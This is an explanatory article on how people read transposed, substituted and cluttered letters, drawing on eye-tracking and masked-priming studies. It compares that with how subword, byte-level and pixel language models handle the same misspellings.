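# Why people can read misspelled and scrambled text, and whether language models that read pixels can too

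## What a reader, a tokenizer and a pixel model each receive

People can often read a word that has two letters swapped, a digit in place of a letter, or stray marks between its letters. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can stumble over the same words, partly because most of them never receive individual letters. Some researchers have therefore built models that read text as an image, reasoning that a misspelled word still looks much like the correct one.

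The best-known demonstration that people can read scrambled text is a paragraph that circulated on the internet in September 2003. Its anonymous author cited research at Cambridge University for the claim that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters stay in place. No such research took place there. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge institute with a large group working on language, learned of the paragraph when a journalist called to ask for its source, and its staff knew of nobody in the city studying the question. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) called the statement a hoax. They measured how people read sentences of this kind and found that swapped letters nearly always made reading at least slightly harder.

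There was a real study behind it, but at Nottingham, where Graham Rawlinson wrote a doctoral thesis in 1976 on how letter position affects word recognition. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he recalled that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors in a page of muddled text.

The rule in the message is nevertheless false. The Cambridge unit's staff applied it to news headlines, and one became "aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient). Every first and last letter is in place, but most people have to work to read it. Readers must also use the order of the inner letters, since they can tell "salt" from "slat".

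The original is easy to read mostly because of its choice of words and swaps. In the sentence that begins "the rset can be a toatl mses", eight of the fifteen words are intact, many of them small grammatical words. Most of the swaps involve neighbouring letters, they tend to preserve the sound of the word, and the sentence is predictable. Staff at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit rewrote the opening for *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later version of their explanation. They moved the letters further and changed the sound, and got "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". The original paragraph still circulates on social media, and the linguist Karen Stollznow was correcting it again in April 2026, in *Sramcbled wrods*. It is a hand-picked easy case for testing people, and a worse test of language models because the web text on which developers train them contains many copies of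 the paragraph with its solution.

### Transposition, substitution and clutter

A character-level perturbation changes the characters of a text but not its intended words. Transposition swaps letters within a word, as in "jugde" for "judge", and several swaps together make a scramble. Substitution replaces a letter with another letter, a digit or a symbol, as in "c0urt" for "court". Clutter keeps the letters in order but adds something in or around them, such as full stops, spaces or visual noise, as in "h o u s e" for "house".

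Substitutions vary in how much they change a word's appearance. Hitting a neighbouring key can put a quite different shape in the word, while scanning software confuses "rn" with "m" because they look alike. The smallest visual changes come from homoglyphs, letters from another script that most fonts draw just like a familiar one, such as the Cyrillic "а". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) includes the swap of Latin "a" for Cyrillic "а" in a set of tests for language models.

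Real typing errors do not fit neatly into these categories. People also drop and add letters, and software that simulates typos usually mixes several kinds of error at a chosen rate. A single figure for "typos" therefore averages over changes that may affect a model quite differently.

### From a sentence to numbers

A language model computes with lists of numbers called vectors, so a sentence has to be converted into vectors first. Most models use a subword tokenizer for this. Before training the model, its developers run an algorithm over a large body of text to choose a vocabulary of pieces. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches a set size. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary size of 50,257.

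A tokenizer cuts a sentence into pieces from its vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. That number selects a row in a table of vectors. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995. The number 995 doesn't show that "world" contains an "r". If the model can spell, it has learned spelling indirectly, from training text.

Tokenizers usually keep a frequent word as one piece, and they split rare strings into fragments. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", in which "is" and "great" stay whole while "tiktoken" splits into "t", "ik" and "token". A typo turns a frequent word into a rare string. Altıntaş and colleagues show this with "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizers of GPT-2 and GPT-4o both have a single piece for "doctor", but they split "doctro" into "doct" and "ro",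 and Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the typo into "do", "ct" and "ro". A fragment can also be a misleading word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the typo "youneg" for "young" splits into "you" and "neg".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared random character replacement with whole-word deletion at the same rate, counting the token edits that separated each damaged sequence from the original. Replacing characters caused four to ten times as many token edits. But when they matched the two kinds of damage for token edits, removing a content word shifted a model's internal representation more than respelling one did, so a respelled word evidently still gives the model some usable information.

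A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and in the standard encoding, UTF-8, an unaccented English letter takes one byte while a Cyrillic letter takes two. ByT5, a byte-level model, has a vocabulary of 259 entries and receives "doctro" as the letters of "doctor" with the last two swapped. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) relies on the observation that substituting one character leaves most byte positions unchanged but often breaks a subword token into unrelated pieces. Byte-level models need more tokens for the same text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2.

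For a pixel language model, a program draws the sentence as an image in some font and cuts the image into small patches, and the model converts each patch into a vector. The model has no vocabulary, so no string can fall outside it. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a pixel model, PIXEL, with the subword model BERT on text full of simulated typos. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input grew by about 29% as its tokenizer broke words into fragments, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%, presumably because some typos were deletions.

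Vision-language models are general assistants that accept both typed text and images. Typed text goes through a subword tokenizer. A separate component cuts an image into patches and converts them into vectors, which join the text vectors in the same sequence. Pasting "p1anet" into a chat window therefore tests the tokenizer route, while uploading a screenshot of it tests the image route, even though the model is the same. Any advantage from pixels is available only when the text arrives as an image.

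### One word in five spellings

The table shows how "planet" appears in the three kinds of input. The bytes are exact, but the token column is based on how tokenizers generally behave and on one rule for GPT-2's tokenizer. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, that tokenizer splits text wherever letters meet digits or punctuation before it uses its vocabulary.

| Spelling | Subword tokens | Bytes (UTF-8) | Picture |
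|---|---|---|---|
| planet | Usually one piece, like other common words | 112 108 97 110 101 116 | The reference image |
| plaent | Several pieces, as with "doctro" | The same six numbers, with 110 and 101 exchanged | The same six shapes, two of them in each other's places |
| p1anet | At least three pieces under GPT-2's rule: "p", "1" and the remainder | One number of the six differs: 49 instead of 108 | One thin upright stroke in place of another |
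| p.l.a.n.e.t | Eleven pieces under GPT-2's rule, one per character | Eleven numbers, with 46 between the letters | All the letters intact, further apart, with dots between them |
| plаnet, with Cyrillic "а" | Pieces that break around the foreign letter | Seven numbers: 208 176 instead of 97 | No visible change in most fonts |

All four alterations break up the token, including the one that people can't see. Some tokenizers discard the word entirely. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, multilingual BERT's tokenizer replaced a whole Turkish word containing "ğ" with one placeholder for unknown text.

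The changes are smaller in the byte column, but they don't always match what a reader sees. The Cyrillic letter looks the same on the page as the letter it replaces, yet it changes the bytes more than the digit 1 does, because it alters a value and also shifts every later byte by one place.

The changes in the picture column range from none to large, which gives a prediction to test. If pixel models are robust because of the picture they receive, their lead over subword models should be largest where the picture barely changes, as with look-alike characters and "1" for "l", and smallest where letters change places. The look-alike result is close to guaranteed, because where a font draws both letters identically, the model gets the same image and doesn't need to learn anything to handle the swap. When letters change places, as in "plaent", the image has letter shapes in the wrong places, so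 a pixel model that copes with it must have learned to, much as a subword model would have to.

The effect of clutter, such as the periods in "p.l.a.n.e.t", is harder to predict. The letters are unchanged, but the word is wider, so the grid that divides the image into patches cuts each letter at a different point. This would hardly affect a person's reading, but most of the patches are new to a model trained only on words at normal spacing.

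The prediction also doesn't match how people read. According to the Cambridge unit's staff, people cope much better with letters in the wrong order than with wrong letters, so they should find "plaent" easier to read than a spelling with two unrelated letters in the middle. A pixel model that did well on look-alikes and badly on swaps would be robust in a different way from human readers.

### Clean accuracy and relative accuracy loss

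Clean accuracy is the share of test items a model gets right on unaltered text. Relative accuracy loss is the share of that accuracy which disappears when someone alters the text:

relative accuracy loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered text) ÷ clean accuracy

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of its clean accuracy, a relative loss of 25%. Tang and colleagues use this measure, as do Altıntaş and colleagues. It allows comparisons between models with different clean accuracies, which are usual here because pixel models tend to start lower.

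Relative loss can also make a weak model look better than it is. Tang and colleagues tested their models on MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT fell from 76.2% on clean text to 58.1% at the 40% typo rate, a relative loss of 23.7%. PIXEL-base fell from 62.2% to 57.8%, a loss of 7.2%. The pixel model is far more robust by this measure, but BERT was still 0.3 points more accurate at the 40% typo rate.

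The smallest model, PIXEL-tiny, had the lowest relative loss of the three, about 1%, as its accuracy fell from 36.4% to 36.0%. But guessing among the three possible answers gets about 33%, so PIXEL-tiny had hardly learned the task and its accuracy had little room to fall. Tang and colleagues warn against treating a small change in such a model's accuracy as useful robustness. As a share of the margin above guessing, the loss was about 42% for BERT, 15% for PIXEL-base and 16% for PIXEL-tiny. By this measure, PIXEL-tiny is no more robust than PIXEL-base, but PIXEL-base is still more robust than BERT.

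Small test sets also make models hard to compare. Altıntaş and colleagues built their general-knowledge tests from 40 base questions in each language, and some of their relative losses are negative, meaning that a model answered slightly more questions correctly after the text was altered. One model's relative loss was −0.07 on English questions with substituted characters. The substitutions probably did not help it, so a gap of a few hundredths between two models on a test of that size is weak evidence that one handles altered text better.

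## Reading-speed and eye-movement experiments

### Swapped letters in whole sentences

Rayner and colleagues tested the claim in the Cambridge email on thirty students at the University of Durham, who read eighty sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers swapped two letters in every content word (nouns, verbs and the like) longer than four letters, about 40% of all words. They swapped inner letters in some sentences ("probelm"), the last two letters in others ("problme"), and the first two in others ("rpoblem"). The remaining sentences kept their normal spelling for comparison.

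The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 with inner letters swapped (about 12% more time for the same text), to 189 with final letters swapped (35%) and to 163 with first letters swapped (56%). Most of the words were intact, so the delay on each altered word must have been larger than these averages. If all of the delay fell on the altered words, an inner swap added about 70 milliseconds a word and a first-letter swap about 330, more than the 235 milliseconds an average word took in normal text.

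A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps and take in text during the pauses between them, called fixations. On normal sentences, the eye tracker recorded an average of 10.4 fixations per sentence, lasting 236 milliseconds on average, and 15% were regressions, meaning returns to earlier text. With first letters swapped, the students made 13.0 fixations per sentence, averaging 259 milliseconds, and 21.5% were regressions. The number of fixations rose by a quarter and their length by only a tenth, so the extra reading time came mostly from additional fixations.

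Comprehension suffered less than speed. The students answered questions about 30% of the sentences, and their accuracy was high. Yet half of them said they did not understand a few of the words, so people can get the point of a sentence without identifying every word. Tests of language models usually report only accuracy, and relative accuracy loss does not measure anything like the extra time people spend reading.

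Rayner and colleagues regard their figures as an underestimate because they did not alter short words or grammatical words. They also swapped only one pair of neighbouring letters in each altered word, whereas the rule in the email allows the inner letters to appear in any order. The position of the swap matters too. In earlier work by Christianson, Johnson and Rayner, "susnhine", where the swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine", was harder to read than "sunhsine", where it falls within "shine".

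### Replaced letters

Replacing letters seems to slow people down far more than swapping their positions. The main evidence is Rayner and Kaiser's *Reading Mutilated Text* (1975), which varied the position of the replaced letters and how much the new letters looked like the originals. For example, "problem" became "pncblem" with similar inner letters and "prkylem" with dissimilar ones. The table compares their results, as Rayner and colleagues summarise them, with the Durham results for swaps. Each figure is a multiple of normal reading time.

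| Position of the altered letters | Swapped | Replaced by similar-looking letters | Replaced by dissimilar letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1.12 | 2 | 3 |
| Final | 1.35 | 2 | 3 |
| First | 1.56 | 2.5 | 4 |

Comprehension also suffered with every kind of replacement except similar-looking inner letters.

The columns come from different groups of readers doing different tasks. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2016), in *Parafoveal Preprocessing of Word Initial Trigrams During Reading in Adults and Children*, describe Rayner and Kaiser's readers as sixth-graders reading aloud, while the Durham readers were university students. Differences in age and task may therefore explain some of the gap between swaps and replacements, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large and regular. The preview experiments below also find a gap in the same direction, with the same adults reading both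 kinds of alteration.

People evidently use letter shapes when they read, since replacing letters with dissimilar ones slowed reading at least 1.5 times as much as replacing them with similar ones. But swapping two letters slowed reading much less than replacing two letters with look-alikes, even though a swap puts the wrong shape in two places.

Swapped letters and replaced letters disrupt reading by different amounts, which limits how much of the human ability can come from guessing from context. The rest of the sentence gives the same clues to a word in both cases, so if readers relied on context alone, both changes would disrupt reading equally.

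### Previews at the edge of vision

Readers start processing a word before they look directly at it. In English, they can identify letters up to six or seven characters to the right of the point of gaze, and can detect cruder information, such as the position of spaces, from 14 or 15 characters away. Preview experiments test what readers learn about a word during this early processing.

The researcher picks a target word in the middle of a sentence and sets an invisible boundary just before it. Until the reader's gaze crosses the boundary, the screen shows a preview in the target's place, which may be a misspelling. The program then replaces the preview with the correct word. This happens while the eyes are jumping, when vision is blurred, so readers usually don't notice. Every reader ends up looking at the correct word, and how long they look at it depends on how useful the preview was.

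Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, ran this experiment with 100 students and staff at the University of Southampton, using sixty sentences. For the target "monkey", the preview was "monkey", "mnokey" (two letters swapped) or "mrekey" (two letters replaced). When readers looked at the target exactly once, they spent an average of 222 milliseconds on it after the correct preview, 230 after the one with swapped letters and 256 after the one with replaced letters. Compared with the correct preview, the swapped one added only 5 to 10 milliseconds on the four measures the researchers analysed, and on one of those the difference was not statistically significant.

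This is the transposed-letter effect in ordinary sentence reading. Readers had evidently begun to register a word's letters while still looking at the previous word, and those letters helped even in the wrong order. The same advantage for swapped letters appears in single-word experiments.

Readers tolerate some letter swaps better than others. Pagán and colleagues altered letters among the first three of the preview, testing adults and children aged eight and nine. For "captain", swapping the first two letters ("acptain") or the second and third ("cpatain") gave a better preview than replacing the same letters. Swapping the first and third ("pactain") was no better than replacing them ("gartain"). Readers seem to tolerate swaps of adjacent letters much more readily than swaps across another letter. Johnson, Perea and Rayner had already found in 2007 that swapped inner letters gave a better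 preview than replaced ones, while swapped final letters did not.

These effects are small because the reader sees "mrekey" only from the corner of the eye, and then looks directly at the correct word. The experiment is a good way to compare swaps with replacements, but its 34-millisecond gap is not an estimate of how long it takes to read "mrekey" itself.

### Children, older readers and skill

When people look directly at misspelled words, reading skill makes more difference among children than anyone has found among adults. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2021), in *The influence of children's reading ability on initial letter position encoding*, gave children and adults sentences in which the longer words had two letters swapped, and the letters stayed swapped while they read. Swapping the first and third letters disrupted both groups most, and swapping the second and third disrupted them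 least. The disruption lasted longer in children than in adults, and longest in the less skilled children. The children in the 2016 preview experiment behaved much like adults, but they were eight or nine with an average reading age of about eleven, so they were probably a poor guide to children in general.

Better guessing doesn't seem to explain why some children read better than others. In *Effects of Grapheme Substitutions in Text*, Allington and Strange had fifteen good and fifteen poor fourth-grade readers read aloud two passages containing slightly altered words. The good readers were faster and misread fewer words. But when they made a mistake, they were no more likely than the poor readers to say something that fitted the text.

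Older adults can also read text with swapped letters well. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared twenty young adults with twenty people aged 65 to 76, using sentences with a swap in every word of five letters or more. Both groups did well on the comprehension questions, with an average of 94% correct. Afterwards they went through the sentences again and circled any word they did not understand. Of the forty readers, 31 circled none of the altered words, and nobody circled more than two. They did circle nine in ten of the random strings mixed in, such as "eoynam". This is a better result than the one from Durham, where half the readers reported words they had not understood, but Warrington's readers were seeing the words for a second time and had no time limit.

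Older adults read more slowly in general, and swapped first letters slowed them by about half a second more per sentence than they slowed young adults. The extra time went on rereading. In a second experiment, with new readers, the program corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it, and the extra delay disappeared. So older people handle swapped letters as well as the young do on a first look, but they may check more afterwards.

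Lee and colleagues tested whether skilled adult readers differ in how much swapped and replaced previews affect them, and found little difference. Their 100 participants read the sixty sentences and took tests of vocabulary, spelling, comprehension, word reading, naming speed and working memory. People with larger vocabularies and better spelling spent less time on the target words, but the previews affected them about as much as they affected everyone else. All the participants were native speakers without known reading difficulties, and their average age was about 20, so the result may not hold for weaker readers. In a similar experiment, Kirkby and colleagues found a smaller gap between swapped and replaced previews among adults with dyslexia.

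### Crowding, spacing and extra marks

The best-studied cause of difficulty in reading cluttered text is crowding, which makes a letter hard to identify when others are too close to it. Researchers measure it by the critical spacing, the smallest gap at which a person can still identify the letter reliably. *The role of visual crowding in eye movements during reading* (Chiu and Drieghe, 2023) puts critical spacing at about half the letter's distance from the point of gaze, so a letter twice as far away needs twice as much space. Ordinary print gives letters enough space near the point of gaze but too little further out, so readers have to keep moving their eyes to identify new letters.

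The size of that zone correlates with reading speed. In *The case for the visual span as a sensory bottleneck in reading*, Legge, Cheung and colleagues (2007) combined data from four studies and found that each additional letter a reader could recognise without moving the eyes was associated with a 39% increase in reading speed. That same year, Pelli and colleagues and Levi and colleagues each measured crowding separately from sharpness of sight. According to Chiu and Drieghe, crowding, not sharpness, accounted for the correlation with reading speed.

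It is less settled how far crowding explains why some people read faster than others. *Age-related changes in crowding and reading speed* (2017), a study of young and older adults, reports a correlation of −0.39, or about 15% of the variation in speed. *Individual differences in crowding predict reading speed in rapid serial visual presentation*, a conference abstract from work by Pelli's group for Meta, reports almost the same correlation, −0.38, when words were flashed one at a time, but none for ordinary reading. The evidence is stronger for differences between fonts. In Bruns, Majaj and colleagues (2026), *Crowding explains reading speed and comfort*, 26 to 49 people read text in each of 24 fonts. Crowding distance explained 55% of the variance in ordinary reading speed and 73% of the variance in comfort, and the fonts with the most crowding had connected, broken or compressed letters.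 Someone who disguises text by joining letters or breaking their strokes is in effect choosing a high-crowding font.

Crowding also suggests that an inserted full stop or stray stroke, as one more neighbour, should do most harm when it sits tight against the letters and least when the letters move apart to make room for it. However, *Wider Letter-Spacing Facilitates Word Processing but Impairs Reading Rates of Fast Readers* (2020) reports that wider spacing slows fast readers, and cites several eye-tracking studies in which it shortened each fixation but increased the number of fixations. Removing the spaces between words also slows readers of English. It is unclear whether this makes swapped letters more disruptive too, because *Reading without spaces* (2019) describes the two earlier experiments on the question as contradictory.

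Marks that leave the letters clear may have almost no effect on reading. In *Blue hypertext is a good design decision*, underlining a word had no measurable effect on the first fixation, while degrading its print changed the duration by about 7%. This result can't be assumed to hold for crossed-out text, because a strike-through runs across the letters rather than beneath them. *Assessing the influence of letter position in reading normal and transposed texts* (Guérard, Saint-Aubin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Jordan, Thomas and colleagues used a digital filter to degrade letters in continuous text. Degrading the first and last letters of words slowed reading more than degrading the inner ones.

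Distorting the letters themselves can slow reading severely. *Reading sentences of words with rotated letters*, by Blythe and colleagues, reports that even small rotations affected reading. Larger rotations did more harm, as did turning successive letters in different directions. When letters are rotated at random angles, the effect depends heavily on which letters they are. *Why does reading speed decrease when text has randomly rotated letters* compared words made from the ten most confusable letters, such as "q", "d", "u" and "p", with words made from the ten least confusable. Reading speed fell to 19% of its maximum for the confusable set and to 33% for the other. Simple image edits can therefore exceed the limits of human robustness to visual change.

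### Letters, word shape and sentence context

Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, measured how much of reading speed comes from identifying letters, how much from the overall shape of words and how much from the surrounding sentence. They removed each source of information in turn from the text of a mystery novel. They shuffled the words to remove context and alternated capitals and small letters, lIkE tHiS, to remove word shape. To remove letter information, they replaced letters with others that people could not tell from the originals at the edge of vision, where crowding makes individual letters hard to identify. The altered words keep their general look but contain many wrong letters.

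Eleven people aged 17 to 25 read all eight combinations. Words flashed one at a time in the same place, six to a trial, and the program adjusted the pace until the reader got 80% of them right. Because accuracy was held fixed, every effect of the damage shows up as a change in speed. The table gives the average rates in words a minute, and its last column is the difference between the two before it.

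| Letters | Word shape | Words in order | Words shuffled | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 401 | 291 | 110 |
| Intact | Removed | 339 | 250 | 89 |
| Replaced | Intact | 135 | 93 | 42 |
| Replaced | Removed | 91 | 50 | 41 |

Pelli and Tillman fitted these rates with a sum, R = L + W + S, where R is reading speed and L, W and S are the contributions of letters, word shape and sentence context. Each term drops to zero when the researchers remove its source. On average, letters contributed 245 words a minute (62%), word shape 64 (16%) and context 87 (22%). The sum typically differed from the measured rates by 22 words a minute. They concluded that each source adds the same number of words a minute whether or not the others are available.

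In the last column of the table, context added about 100 words a minute when the letters were intact and about 40 when they were not. Pelli and Tillman noticed this interaction but set it aside, because it accounted for about 1% of the variance and was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. It deserves more attention for damaged spelling. Context helped at least as much, in proportion, with damaged letters as with intact ones, but it recovered little of the speed lost to the replacements. Even with the whole sentence in order, readers slowed from 401 words a minute to 135. They took about three times as long as normal, which is in the range that Rayner and Kaiser found for replaced letters.

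Alternating capitals cost only about 15%, a mild penalty for a change that alters every other character code in the text.

The percentages were measured under particular conditions. The words were flashed, which removes the need for eye movements and allows faster reading than a page does. The novel was easy, and a 20% error rate is high for normal reading. One of the eleven readers also read printed pages, aloud and silently, and letters contributed about 55% of that reader's speed in every format. The letter contribution is probably a slight underestimate, because the replacement rule sometimes left a letter unchanged. Readers still managed 50 words a minute with all three sources supposedly removed.

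### Why first letters matter most

Crowding by neighbouring letters seems to explain why damage to the last letter of a word disrupts reading, but not why damage to the first letter disrupts it more. The first and last letters each have a space on one side, so they are easier to see than inner letters, and readers may come to depend on them. Warrington and colleagues report that when Johnson and Eisler filled the spaces between words with # signs, the last letter lost its advantage over the inner letters but the first letter kept it.

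The first letter of a word stands out even in text with no errors. Guérard and colleagues had sixty French-speaking students circle every "r" while reading for comprehension, and the students missed fewer at the start of a word than in the middle or at the end. The last letter stood out only in texts with swapped letters.

Warrington and colleagues mention two further explanations: people may process the letters of a word from left to right, or the first letters may be especially useful for narrowing down which word it could be. Either would make "rpoblem" slow to read. Researchers can't use reading times to distinguish between them, because the time spent on a word includes recognising its letters, settling on a word and going back to check. Computer models of eye movements don't help much either. E-Z Reader and SWIFT, which simulate where readers look and for how long, do not specify how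 people register the order of letters, as Pagán and colleagues (2016) point out. The theories that do specify it were built for single words, and researchers have mostly tested them on words shown outside sentences.

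## Single-word experiments on swapped and replaced letters

Showing people one word at a time removes most of the clues that a sentence would give them for guessing the word. It also lets researchers control the timing of what people see to within a few hundredths of a second. Researchers report the results in milliseconds, and a difference of 10 milliseconds can be large or negligible depending on the task.

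### Lexical decision, masked priming and same-different matching

In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. The correct answer for "jugde" is "not a word". The more a misspelling resembles a real word, the longer people take to reject it and the more often they wrongly accept it. Slow responses and errors are therefore signs of tolerance for misspelling.

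In masked priming experiments, a misspelling, called the prime, appears briefly before the string that participants respond to, called the target. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable* (Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version. A row of hash marks stayed on the screen for 500 milliseconds, a prime in capitals replaced it for 50 milliseconds, and a target in small letters then replaced the prime. Participants had two seconds to decide whether the target was a word. People are mostly unaware of a prime this brief, but it affects how fast they respond. They recognise "judge" faster after "JUGDE", which swaps two letters, than after "JUPTE", which replaces them.

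In same-different matching, the participant sees a reference string, usually for 300 milliseconds, then a second string, and says whether the two match. The task doesn't require recognising words, so the strings can be random consonants, digits or symbols. Researchers can also flash a masked prime just before the second string.

A difference of 15 milliseconds is large for masked priming, where the prime lasts only 50 milliseconds. A misspelled prime can't be expected to help more than the correct spelling does, so its effect is best judged as a share of the correct spelling's benefit. Response times vary far more than 15 milliseconds from one trial to the next, so researchers have to average over many trials. Marcet and colleagues collected about 2,000 responses for each combination of conditions. When people can look at the misspelling for as long as they like, as in ordinary lexical decision,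 differences can exceed 100 milliseconds. None of these figures can be converted into words a minute.

### The transposed-letter effect

The transposed-letter effect appears in all three tasks. In a lexical decision experiment by Carreiras and colleagues, sighted readers had to reject nonwords such as "cholocate", with two letters swapped, and "chotonate", with the same two letters replaced. *Raeding with the fingres* (Baciero, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the swapped versions took 117.5 milliseconds longer to reject than the replaced ones and had an error rate 18.3 percentage points higher.

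Marcet and colleagues measured the effect with masked primes. They tested 51 Spanish speakers on lexical decision and another 51 on same-different matching, using the same 240 words. In half of the words the swapped letters looked alike (such as P and R), and in the other half they looked different (such as L and S). The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Task | Swapped letters | After the correct spelling | After the swapped spelling | After the replaced spelling |
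|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | Look alike | 617 | 621 | 636 |
| Lexical decision | Look different | 614 | 618 | 628 |
| Same-different matching | Look alike | 502 | 506 | 526 |
| Same-different matching | Look different | 497 | 502 | 524 |

Response times after a swapped prime were within 5 milliseconds of those after the correct spelling. Measured against a replaced prime, a swapped prime gave people 71% to 83% of the benefit of the correct spelling.

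People make the same kind of mistake with strings that aren't words. Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, showed 32 people pairs of six-consonant strings, with no primes. Participants wrongly called the strings identical 52% of the time when two neighbouring letters had been swapped, as in DKLNFT and DLKNFT, and 20% of the time when two neighbouring letters had been replaced. The gap of 33 points shrank to 14 when one letter stood between the altered letters and to 8 when two did. Knowledge of particular words can't have caused these errors.

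How far letters move seems to matter more than how many are swapped. *A backwards glance at words* (2017) describes experiments in which primes with several pairs of neighbouring letters swapped still sped up recognition of the correct word.

### Look-alike letters and swapped letters

Marcet and colleagues also tested whether people tolerate swapped letters for the same reason that they tolerate look-alike letters. They first checked that resemblance matters when one letter replaces another. Thirty people decided whether letter strings such as "neutral" were words. They took 593 milliseconds after NEUTRAL, 601 after NEVTRAL, where V resembles the missing U, and 608 after NEZTRAL. The benefit of resemblance was small but clearly above zero in the statistical analysis.

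The main experiments compared swaps of similar-looking letters with swaps of different-looking ones. DERPESIÓN swaps the P and R of DEPRESIÓN, so each position holds a letter that looks like the right one. EXPUSLIÓN swaps the L and S of EXPULSIÓN, which look quite different. If people lose track of letter order because they are unsure which letter they saw where, DERPESIÓN should prime its word better than EXPUSLIÓN does.

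The advantage of swapped primes over replaced ones was almost the same for look-alike and dissimilar pairs. The estimated difference was 0.9 milliseconds in lexical decision (95% interval −5.9 to 7.8) and −1.3 milliseconds in matching (−7.5 to 4.9). According to Marcet and colleagues, the result fits best with theories in which readers first identify letters independently of their exact shape and then register their order. On this view, resemblance helps people identify a letter from an imperfect shape, but tolerance for order arises later, when the letter's shape no longer matters.

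On this account, the two abilities are separate, so a person or a model could have one without the other. Marcet and colleagues cite further support from matching experiments without primes. In these, similar-looking characters confused people about as much whether or not the characters were letters, but swapped characters confused them more when they were letters. The reading-speed results also fit this account, since swapping letters slowed people much less than replacing them with similar-looking ones.

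The lack of a difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Swapped primes were within about 5 milliseconds of the correct spelling, so a look-alike swap that worked as well as the correct spelling would have produced an improvement no larger than the experiment's margin of error. The look-alike and dissimilar swaps also came from different words, though the researchers matched the two sets for frequency and length. Marcet and colleagues add that resemblance could briefly affect letter order at an early stage without changing response times, and they suggest recording brain activity to check.

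### Digits and symbols in place of letters

Leet, a style of writing that dates from the early 1980s, relies on readers to see digits as letters, as in "l0tt3ry" for "lottery". Much of its development came from people trying to get past text filters. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested whether people who have never learned leet can read it.

One set of primes replaced at least three letters in each of 240 Spanish words of six to eight letters with digits, using 4 for A, 3 for E, 1 for I and 5 for S. Another set used symbols that look like letters, such as € for E and a triangle for A. Each prime appeared for 50 milliseconds before a target in capitals, and participants decided whether the target was a word. In the first experiment, with 28 students, responses were 4 milliseconds slower after digit primes than after correctly spelled primes, and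 2 milliseconds faster after symbol primes. Neither difference was statistically significant. A second experiment, with 24 new students, added digits and symbols that don't look like the letters they replaced.

| Prime for MATERIAL | Response time (ms) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The correct spelling | 558 | 2.9% |
| Letter-like digits (M4T3R14L) | 563 | 3.5% |
| Letter-like symbols | 556 | 2.7% |
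| Unrelated symbols | 581 | 4.3% |
| Unrelated digits (M6T2R76L) | 599 | 6.5% |
| Unrelated letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 | 6.9% |

A prime kept almost all of its benefit when three or more of its letters were replaced with similar-looking digits or symbols. Perea and colleagues attribute this to the replacements' resemblance to letters, because symbols, which have no numerical value, worked as well as digits.

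In the lower half of the table, unrelated symbols did about half as much damage as wrong letters, probably because a wrong letter is evidence for some other word, while a symbol only leaves a gap. A row of asterisks in the middle of a word may therefore disguise it less well than a row of misleading letters.

Letters seem to be poorer substitutes than digits, even when both look equally similar to the letters they replace. In *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013) tested primes for "abandon" that used digits and letters matched for resemblance. The similar-looking 484NDON worked better than 676NDON, but the similar-looking HRHNDON worked hardly better than DWDNDON. They suggest that H competes with A because H is itself a letter. The 7-millisecond advantage of NEVTRAL over NEZTRAL shows that look-alike letters can help a little, at least when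 the word contains only one.

Kinoshita and colleagues also showed primes in capitals and targets in small letters. That removes a possible objection to the leet experiments, where both were in capitals and M4T3R14L shared much of its physical shape with the target. As in the preview experiments, though, people see the correct spelling after the altered one, so the prime's benefit doesn't show how easily they would read a whole page of leet.

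### Word shapes and the word superiority effect

*The science of word recognition* (Larson, 2005) traces how psychologists gave up the word-shape model, in which people recognise a word by its overall outline, in favour of one based on letters. The word-shape model is a popular explanation for all of this, since it implies that changes to the letters inside a word hardly matter. Typographers sometimes call the outline a "bouma".

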